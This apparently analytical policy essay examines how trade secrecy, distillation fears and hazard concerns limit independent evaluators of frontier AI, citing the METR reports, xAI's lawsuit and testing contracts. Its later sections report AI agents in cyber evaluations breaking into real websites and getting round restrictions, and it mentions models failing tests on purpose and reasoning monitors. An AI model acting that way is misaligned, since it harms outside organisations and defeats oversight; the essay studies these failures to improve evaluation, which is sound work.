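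When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning. In January 2025 the company said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Some exchanges included requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer.

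*OpenAI and Microsoft sever their exclusive relationship*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions a US threat to punish Chinese companies that distil American models. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. One US official told Reuters in November that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

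So developers have a good reason to hide reasoning from anonymous customers. That reason is much weaker for evaluators, whom a developer can name in a contract and monitor. An evaluator that ran 10,000 test tasks would collect less than a thousandth as many exchanges as Anthropic counted. It would have no obvious use for the transcripts as training material, but it would need to protect them because even a small set of well-chosen examples could help a rival.

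If a model fails a dangerous task and its reasoning is hidden, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether the model lacked the ability or failed on purpose. The evaluator also loses some of the clearest evidence that a model recognised a test. A summary of the reasoning may leave out the sentence that would show either.

A model's full written reasoning is also imperfect evidence. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations of their decisions tended not to match how the models had reached those decisions. Still, Brundage and colleagues include access to written reasoning at AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels of assurance, so a developer that refuses it is withholding something they regard as basic.

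### xAI's case against California

xAI has asked the courts to recognise a much broader claim to secrecy. California's training-data law, AB 2013, has required developers since 1 January 2026 to publish a high-level summary of the data behind their models. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the 12 topics that a summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains personal information. Developers can give ranges for the size of a dataset.

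xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. Developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data, so a list of sources would save competitors some of that work. Publication would destroy the secret, and xAI says the state would be taking its property without compensation. It also argues that the law is too vague and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. On appeal, it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

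On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data transparency law while the case continued. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), he accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its own data to be unusually sensitive. He complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

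The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. It is considering only whether to grant temporary relief. The lower court has paused the rest of the case, and the law remains in force. California maintains that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret that the law would require it to publish. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest pressed the state on the limits of its power to demand information. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to bring similar claims against such laws.

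In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports California, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over material it obtained from other people, particularly personal data and copyrighted works. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a company's selection of public material can be a trade secret even if no single item in it is.

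The summaries developers have published are stronger evidence against xAI. Hattingh, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both released them. OpenAI's summary refers to broad groups such as public material, partner data, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Competitors and people trying to assess a model's risks would learn very little from that.

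AB 2013 requires publication, so a victory for xAI would give developers little reason to refuse confidential access. But Bernal's demand for particulars suits confidential access as well as publication. A developer that turns away an evaluator could at least say which secret is at stake and how a competitor would use it.

### A testing deal between rivals

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic considered evaluating each other's models, even though they are competitors. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that article, gives the proposed terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have looked for vulnerabilities and dangers in the other's models. Each would have had access through an interface to the other's commercially available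 models, but not to unreleased ones. Both companies promised not to keep the other's data.

The companies had done something similar in 2025, when they gave each other access to versions of their models with reduced safeguards, Dataconomy reported. But according to The State of AI, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its models that summer in a dispute over benchmarking, and in January 2026 it cut off xAI's engineers.

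OpenAI and Anthropic's 2026 talks on testing each other's AI got as far as contracts before the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan, who writes for investors, suspects that trade secrets and distillation got in the way. He also suggests that a rival's written warning could become evidence in court if a company released the model anyway. He offers no inside evidence for either explanation.

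The terms make me-too secrecy an unlikely sole cause.

This deal would not have required either side to reveal its training methods, data or model internals, and any customer can already query a released model. Companies sometimes guard information mainly because their rivals do, but distillation is a more plausible obstacle here, because a rival with permission to run extensive tests would collect many outputs useful for training its own model.

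The promise not to keep data addressed that risk, but neither company could easily have checked whether the other had deleted its transcripts. An independent evaluator would pose less of a problem because it has no competing model to train. Talks between the rivals have continued in some form. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety.

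## Who decides what an evaluator may publish

Outside verification is meant to inform people outside the company, such as customers, legislators and other researchers. But a developer can let an evaluator read every log and interview every engineer and still stop the evaluator from telling these people what matters, if the contract gives the developer a say over the report.

If an evaluator needs the developer's approval to publish a report, the developer can suppress its conclusions. If the developer may only remove confidential details, the evaluator can still publish the conclusions, but readers may lose the reasons for believing them. A contract may also stop the evaluator from mentioning the cuts, so readers don't know that anything is missing.

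### Promises in September, negotiations in October

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. These evaluators would check that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

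Both quotations appear in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which reported on 13 October that the two companies had been asking for something different in private. Two people familiar with the talks said that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. The companies also feared that embedded staff would take what they learned to rivals. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the same story, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

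In reply, Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to check and approve reports by newer firms until those firms understand its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large.

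The report relies on anonymous sources and describes bargaining positions, which are weaker evidence than signed contracts. But neither answer, as Stan gives it, is a flat denial. Anthropic's answer confirms that it has final approval over some reports, which is hard to reconcile with "without editorial control" even if the arrangement is temporary. There is a sensible reason for it, since a new firm may not know which details are sensitive. But the firms whose reputations do least to protect their independence also get the least freedom, and Anthropic presumably decides when a firm has learned enough. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that one of the newer evaluators is Accenture, which Anthropic also pays.

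According to Reuters, the two sides discussed at least two safeguards against leaks. Company employees could observe embedded teams as they work, and evaluators embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time.

An observer would see which files an evaluator opens, which might deter deliberate theft. But the observer might also discourage staff from talking openly. For example, an engineer who knows of a skipped test may not mention it in front of a colleague. A company could reduce this problem by letting observers watch the evaluators' computer work but not sit in on interviews.

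An evaluator with enough staff can cope with a ban on individuals working at two companies by forming separate teams. A ban that covered whole organisations would make it hard to compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a single month.

Neither safeguard has much to do with what goes into a report. An evaluator who wanted to sell a training method to a rival would be unlikely to publish it first, so the fear of disloyal evaluators justifies screening, monitoring and cooling-off periods, but not letting a developer edit the findings. The separate reason for controlling publication is that an honest report might reveal a secret. This does happen, and a third person with knowledge of past dealings, quoted by Reuters, says it causes arguments because what companies regard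 as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that the company could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, because a company that cannot change an evaluator's conclusions may still have a great deal of control over which supporting evidence is published.

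### Terms that evaluators have worked under

OpenAI has published parts of its contracts with evaluators, and METR has described its terms for two investigations in 2026, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic.

| | OpenAI's contract excerpts, published November 2025 | Inquiry at OpenAI, August 2026 | Assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's power over the text | Written approval before any publication | Removal of any non-public information | Removal of any non-public information |
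| What the evaluator may say about the terms and cuts | The contract's terms are confidential | The scope and terms in outline; cuts in wording that both sides accept | Whether cuts occurred, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
| Known effect | METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular published reports after review | No more than 30 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning | Loss of most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

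OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its terms for evaluators who test models before release. An evaluator may use its results for non-commercial research and publication, provided that it discloses no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing. OpenAI says that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Reviewing for accuracy gives the company control over much more than secrets, because under these terms it decides whether a claim is accurate if the evaluator disagrees.

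The definition of confidential information matters even more than the approval clause. It covers OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator produced using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date. So an evaluator who finds something alarming a week before launch needs OpenAI's agreement to warn the public before the model is released.

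The definition covers unreleased versions as well as whole models, so it includes the unguarded versions that OpenAI gives to some evaluators. If OpenAI never releases such a version, evaluators would seem to need approval to publish results from it even after the ordinary model is on sale.

Another excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, is less restrictive. The duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work on generally available versions without approval.

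OpenAI names reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular as examples of work published after its review, so evaluators can get approval. But these examples are little evidence of how often OpenAI refuses or asks for changes, because a blocked report would not be on the list, and an evaluator bound to keep the contract's terms confidential could not easily complain. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the excerpts, which outsiders could not otherwise have examined.

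By August 2026 OpenAI had accepted a narrower power in at least one case. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could outline the scope and terms of their work. It could remove any other non-public information, which covers nearly everything people learn while working inside a company.

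OpenAI made some small cuts to protect intellectual property, removing a few quantities and part of one agent's name. The limit on quoting the agents' reasoning had a bigger effect. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim snippets, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others in curly brackets. Fear of distillation hardly explains a difference of about 70 short snippets. Perhaps the exact wording would have revealed something about how OpenAI trains its models. Readers can't judge whether it would have, and for some agents they have only the researchers' paraphrase of what the agent wrote before it joined the attack.

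OpenAI also shaped the report by limiting its scope, so it could keep topics out without redacting them. It chose the dates under investigation and excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its infrastructure, and the quality of its own inquiry and planned fixes. But the researchers received more evidence than first planned. The original plan allowed two days on the premises, and OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

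After reading drafts, OpenAI gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and the researchers changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, METR says that it depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive claims. No publication clause can remove this kind of influence, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften a sentence it has every right to print.

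### The redacted evidence at Anthropic

METR had far deeper access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

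METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

Whether this breaks Amodei's promise depends on whether a key finding includes the evidence for it. The promise concerned key findings, and METR published those. If the evidence counts as part of them, Anthropic exercised a good deal of editorial control. The work began in August, before Amodei made the promise, so the two sides may already have agreed the terms by then.

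The conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny lists the published numbers behind it. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and a calculation that includes other companies' models gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

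So an outsider can inspect one line of evidence and argue about it. But the published results fit both a modest speed-up and a dramatic one, and readers have to trust METR for part of the explanation of why it settled on two. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Other experts might have reached different conclusions.

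Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took part in the August inquiry, had explained shortly before, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), why this kind of loss matters. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI systems, so an evaluator's verdict depends on difficult scientific judgements. Readers will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but they should not also have to trust their judgement. Published evidence lets scientists outside the industry form their own view and exposes bad evaluators, including those a company chose because they would be easy to please.

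Cotra's other argument conflicts more directly with Anthropic's reason for redacting. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to share detailed information privately, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from what each publishes. If a report explains how one company monitors its agents, it is good for other companies to copy the method. A company therefore can't justify removing a passage just because it could help other developers. It matters whether the passage would help them build more capable models or safer ones, and some passages would do both.

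### Secrets that are also embarrassing

Critics of redaction can point to an obvious conflict of interest, because the company that decides what to redact benefits if bad news is removed. Reuters noted that both companies were seeking valuations of a trillion dollars in possible stock-market listings. This shows that a company has a motive to hide bad news, but not that it has done so, since a company with a real secret would also redact.

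A single sentence can contain both a trade secret and a safety finding. An evaluator might write, for example, "The company's agents now choose most of its training experiments by ranking them with method M, and nobody checks the choices." The ranking method is a trade secret and the lack of checks is a safety finding, so an editor can remove the method and keep the finding. If the sentence is "AI agents make 70% of the decisions about training experiments", the number is both the secret and the finding, and the best an editor can do is give a range, such as "more than half".

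Readers cannot tell from the gaps in a published report whether the company removed only secrets. Suppose a draft has 100 passages, of which 20 contain real secrets and ten embarrass the company, with five in both groups. A company that removes only secrets will cut 20 passages, including five embarrassing ones. A company that also removes whatever embarrasses it will cut 25. A reader who sees 25 gaps doesn't know whether the draft contained 25 secrets or 20. The evaluator has read all 100 passages and can tell the two cases apart.

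Anthropic's stated reason makes sense for this subject, because evidence about how a company uses AI to speed up AI research is likely to show how a rival could do the same. The reason also fits Amodei's public position that this acceleration is dangerous and that the industry should slow down. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would remove the same passages and could give the same reason. The evidence Anthropic removed is also what legislators and the public would want to see before deciding whether Amodei is right.

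What Anthropic allowed METR to publish is better evidence of its motives. On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

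METR had read the private version of that risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its private central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

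The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out an uncertainty that the company had recorded internally. It is hard to see what rivals would have gained from reading about that uncertainty. Of the known omissions, this one most supports the charge of self-interest. Yet Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's review, and the comparison was still published. A company determined to hide awkward facts would probably have removed that passage first. The episode is good evidence against wholesale suppression, though it cannot rule out selective cuts elsewhere.

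### Limits on the developer's control

The easiest remedy is to mark every redaction. The August report uses curly brackets to mark paraphrased reasoning, and a line such as "OpenAI removed a number here" could mark a missing figure. Readers can then see where evidence is missing, though not whether it matters. Marking doesn't work when the mark itself would reveal too much. METR says that some of Anthropic's redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide, so it instead published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

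An evaluator can also state whether the missing material affects its conclusions. METR's statements have differed from case to case, which suggests that they are informative. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that none of the four companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the text. It said the same about OpenAI in August. In November, however, it said that most of the best evidence was missing.

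METR went further in October 2025, when it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot risk report from Anthropic and commented publicly on the company's redaction decisions. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) drew on a version that contained five passages missing from the public text. An evaluator who sees both versions can say whether the cuts make the company look better, which ordinary readers cannot check.

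This remedy works only if the contract guarantees it. If the contract's terms are confidential and the evaluator needs approval for every publication, the evaluator may not be free to say that the company cut anything. Even a guaranteed statement depends on the evaluator's independence. METR and OpenAI negotiated the wording that describes particular redactions in the August report, and METR's footnote about its relations with companies applies to that wording too.

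A regulator could receive the full report while the public gets the redacted one. The regulator could check whether the redactions were justified, and a duty of confidence would protect any trade secrets it saw. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, a comparison that supports giving a regulator the full report. Bank supervisors publish little of what they find, but they report to an agency that can order the bank to change. The bank cannot choose them or decline to renew their contract. METR, by contrast, can publish its conclusions but cannot make Anthropic act on them.

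For this to work, an agency would need legal authority and staff who can understand the reports. Reuters reported that the field has no agreed standards or legislation for independent reviews, and bills that would change this are still proposals. A regulator would also do little for Cotra's purpose, because outside scientists would still not see the evidence.

The last possibility is a neutral arbiter, employed by neither side, who reads the disputed passage in private. The company would have to name the secret and explain how a competitor could use it. If the company convinced the arbiter, the evaluator would try to rewrite the finding without the secret, and the arbiter would decide whether the new wording was fair. Judges already inspect confidential documents in private when parties to a lawsuit disagree about disclosing them. An arbiter could work under contract, without a new law, and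 would be most useful in mixed cases where a range or a paraphrase can convey the finding without revealing the secret.

The objections to an arbiter are practical. One more person would see the secret, and few people who haven't worked for one of the companies understand frontier training well enough to judge a claim about it. The parties would need to share the cost and agree on the arbiter before any dispute arose. They would also need to set the company a deadline of days and let the evaluator publish if the company missed it. Otherwise the company could use the procedure to hold back a warning until after it had released the model.

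## Hazardous information and the hazards of testing

A passage in an evaluator's report can be free of trade secrets and still be unfit to publish, because it would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. People who raise this objection often run three claims together:

- Published details of a test teach attackers.
- Evaluators acquire dangerous knowledge, which they could leak or misuse.
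- A model with its safeguards off is dangerous to test, whatever anyone writes about it afterwards.

These claims need separate answers. Removing hazardous information from a report does not contain a model during the test, and evaluators will still remember what the model wrote, however well sealed the test environment is.

### What a report could teach an attacker

In a typical biological evaluation, a model answers questions about laboratory work, and the evaluator compares its score with human experts' scores. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting such chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Their examples of hazardous details are how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to carry out critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about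 particular pathogens.

Few of STREAM's 28 criteria come close to requiring hazardous information. Most cover details such as how many questions the test had, who marked the answers, which version of the model took it, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how well people did. Knowing that a test had 33 questions doesn't help an attacker, but it helps a reader judge how precise the score is. If a model gets 60% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so a small lead over the experts is weak evidence that the model is better.

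The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out its members' preliminary views on who should see which parts of a biological evaluation. The last column of the table follows the Forum, and the estimates of what an attacker would gain are rough judgements.

| Part of the report | What an attacker would gain | Who should see it, according to the Forum |
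|---|---|---|
| Method of analysis and limits of the study | Almost nothing | The public, in most cases |
| Human scores and the participants' expertise | Almost nothing | The public |
| Overall scores and risk level | A hint about which model to choose | The public, unless the result itself exposes a threat |
| Sample question | Little, once someone has removed the hazardous parts | The public, with those parts removed |
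| Full threat model (who might attack, with what, and how) | A plan, with the hardest steps marked | Trusted experts, agencies and other developers |
| Techniques for drawing out the model's full ability | Ways to get more from the model | Mostly the same trusted group, though experts disagree |
| Specific ways to exploit the model | A working method | Those who need it to act, until a fix or a set period such as 12 months |

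STREAM also calls for a threat model, but an outline is enough: the type of attacker, the type of weapon, and the AI ability that would help the attacker. That lets readers judge whether a test is relevant without giving anyone an attack plan.

The disagreement about techniques matters because a low score may only mean that the evaluator did not try hard. In cyber tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An evaluator can publish the token budget, and whether scores were still rising when testing stopped, without publishing its prompts.

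Developers can also disclose a successful attack on safeguards without revealing how to repeat it. OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, meaning one pattern of attack that works across many requests, but did not publish the wording. The Forum's biological guidance is more cautious and would keep even a vague account of an exploitable model within trusted networks.

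The difference is partly justified. A developer can often block a jailbreak or repair a software flaw, after which the details are of little use to an attacker. There is no equivalent fix for a pathogen, so some biological details may have to stay secret indefinitely.

### Omissions that hazard cannot explain

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. No report contained a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Security may partly explain the first two gaps, but it is a poor explanation for the third.

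Google's report had a more revealing omission, because it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other published work, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One comparison was imperfect, since the humans had taken a harder version of the test. The expert scores were already public, so leaving them out did not protect against misuse. The omission may have been careless, but it made the results look much less alarming.

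A test's format is equally harmless to publish and can matter just as much. On a test of virology troubleshooting, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one answer. When they had to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the improvement appeared only in the harder format. The test's designers recommended that format only after OpenAI's report came out, so this is not a criticism of OpenAI.

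Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show how much a company can safely disclose. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with "some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic was blunter in the June card for Mythos 5, writing that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

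These statements may attract the wrong people's attention, which the Frontier Model Forum treats as a separate hazard. But they contain no instructions, and they let outsiders challenge the judgement. In a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, for example, MCNAIR noted that the newest automated test it knew of for expert-level weapons help dated from an earlier model's card, published in May. Readers can ask whether an older test is still hard enough without having any dangerous knowledge.

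McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer show details that really are hazardous to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement about them in its report. A report that does this is not marked down for omitting the details. This requires outside access, so a developer that cites hazardous information as a reason to keep evaluators out also gives up the best way to make its omissions credible.

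Some experts the Forum consulted also expect more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model's answers are useless to an attacker, showing some of them should do little harm. The questions may still be sensitive, but if the developer says the answers are harmless, it can hardly call them too dangerous for a vetted evaluator to read.

### Evaluators and government institutes

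Evaluators do learn dangerous things. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can fine-tune a model and examine its filters will find out what harm it can do, how to get around its protections, and where the filters fail. A thief could steal the evaluator's notes on these findings. A malicious evaluator with access to a version that never refuses requests could also use it to carry out a cyberattack.

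Confidentiality agreements and screening help protect hazardous information, as they do trade secrets. Giving each evaluator only the information the job requires also helps. This limit works better for hazardous information than for training methods, because most checks can be done without seeing anything hazardous. An evaluator can verify the statistics of a biological test, or find out whether the company followed its own release rules, without reading the model's answers about pathogens.

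Developers may lack the most sensitive weapons knowledge themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside help particularly in classified areas, where developers may not have the necessary data or expertise. If government specialists test the model, they don't have to teach the company's staff what a dangerous answer looks like.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work in the United States. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, and their agreements with CAISI support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government can take part, and an interagency group of national security experts provides feedback. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by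 May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

AISI has similar access in Britain. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that developers let AISI, as a trusted testing partner, switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI runs the models on virtual machines isolated from its other systems and publishes some of its findings.

An evaluator without security clearance cannot attend a classified test or read the intelligence behind it. It also cannot compare a model's answer with what weapons scientists know but have never published, so it cannot confirm or dispute an official finding that the answer reveals a real secret. It can still use unclassified questions, attack the safeguards, and check how the company used its test results to reach a decision. Claims about security, internal monitoring or the pace of AI research rarely depend on weapons secrets.

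A drawback of government testing is that the agency may tell the public very little. In August 2026 the White House previewed a framework for evaluating models to several frontier developers. Some outlets reported that it did not plan to publish the framework, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*. Giving an agency the dangerous details can make it safe for a developer to leave them out of a public report, but it does not replace that report.

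### Tests that reached real systems

To measure the most a model can do, evaluators have to remove protections that would hide its abilities. In biology, the immediate result of such a test is usually text, which people can lock away. In a cyber test, however, the model takes actions, and in the summer of 2026 some of those actions affected people outside the test.

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had reached the public internet and exceeded their intended limits during two outside cyber evaluations. AISI ran one and had deliberately allowed internet access. The security firm Irregular ran the other and had meant to keep it offline, but a model broke into a real website. Both evaluations used reduced safeguards.

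AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, some of them directed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The behaviour had begun three days before AISI discovered it through general security monitoring, as AISI had no system for watching that evaluation while it ran. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the discovery and found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

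Anthropic had reported similar problems on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, in which the company found six that had led to unauthorised access at three organisations. That rate, about one run in 23,500, is far below AISI's, but the two figures cover very different mixtures of tests. All six runs involved a test environment supplied by Irregular. Anthropic concluded that testing without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

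On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside testing, including when to allow internet access or lowered safeguards, how to isolate and monitor a test, and when to stop it. It announced no new safeguards of its own. Irregular told OpenAI that it had added safeguards to its environment. AISI announced tighter network controls and live monitoring, and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

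Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the tests have no internet access, and evaluators verify this before each test begins. Evaluators also tell the model exactly what is off limits, and a monitor ends any run that breaks the rules. Anthropic then resumed outside cyber evaluations, which suggests that it considered the danger manageable.

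### The same risk inside the company

The most serious of the summer's incidents began during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI had not extended the strong safeguards on its public products to all internal evaluations. Its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning were not running on those tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

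Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Agents had also begun to get round restrictions during training in May.

OpenAI has since introduced stronger isolation. It also requires staff to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company acknowledged that more capable models are riskier to develop and test internally, in a statement quoted by eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

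A developer cannot avoid the danger by keeping evaluators out, because it would still have to test its models without safeguards or release them without knowing what they can do.

Outside testing adds some risk. Each additional test environment can be set up badly, and when two organisations share the work, each may assume that the other has checked the setup. Anthropic blamed its July incidents on a misunderstanding of this kind. It also admitted that its earlier security drive had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". These are good reasons to inspect an evaluator's test environment, and a developer could reasonably refuse to supply a model without safeguards until the evaluator fixes any faults. The developer's own environment should have to pass the same inspection.

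### How much to withhold, and from whom

A developer is right to keep pathogen details and full threat models from the public, and to withhold working jailbreaks at least until it has fixed the weaknesses they exploit. Sample sizes, human baselines, scores and the testers' qualifications belong in the public report. In rare cases a score may itself reveal a new threat, and the developer should then say that it has withheld a result and name the independent party that has seen it.

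Developers can justify withholding much less from evaluators. Evaluators should see hazardous material when the claim they are checking depends on it, and government staff with security clearances can handle material that is too sensitive for anyone else. These hazards give developers almost no reason to refuse to give interviews, share decision records or provide access to a model with its safeguards on.

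Anthropic's handling of its own incidents followed roughly this division. It said it could publish only one lightly redacted transcript for now, to protect the organisations affected, but it discussed giving METR all the transcripts. While assembling them for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January.

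## Checking claims without revealing the secrets behind them

People who have seen a developer's secret still know it afterwards, however carefully the developer chose them. Several research groups are therefore trying to find ways for an evaluator to confirm a claim without seeing the material behind it. If this worked cheaply for every claim, developers would lose most of their grounds for refusing deep access.

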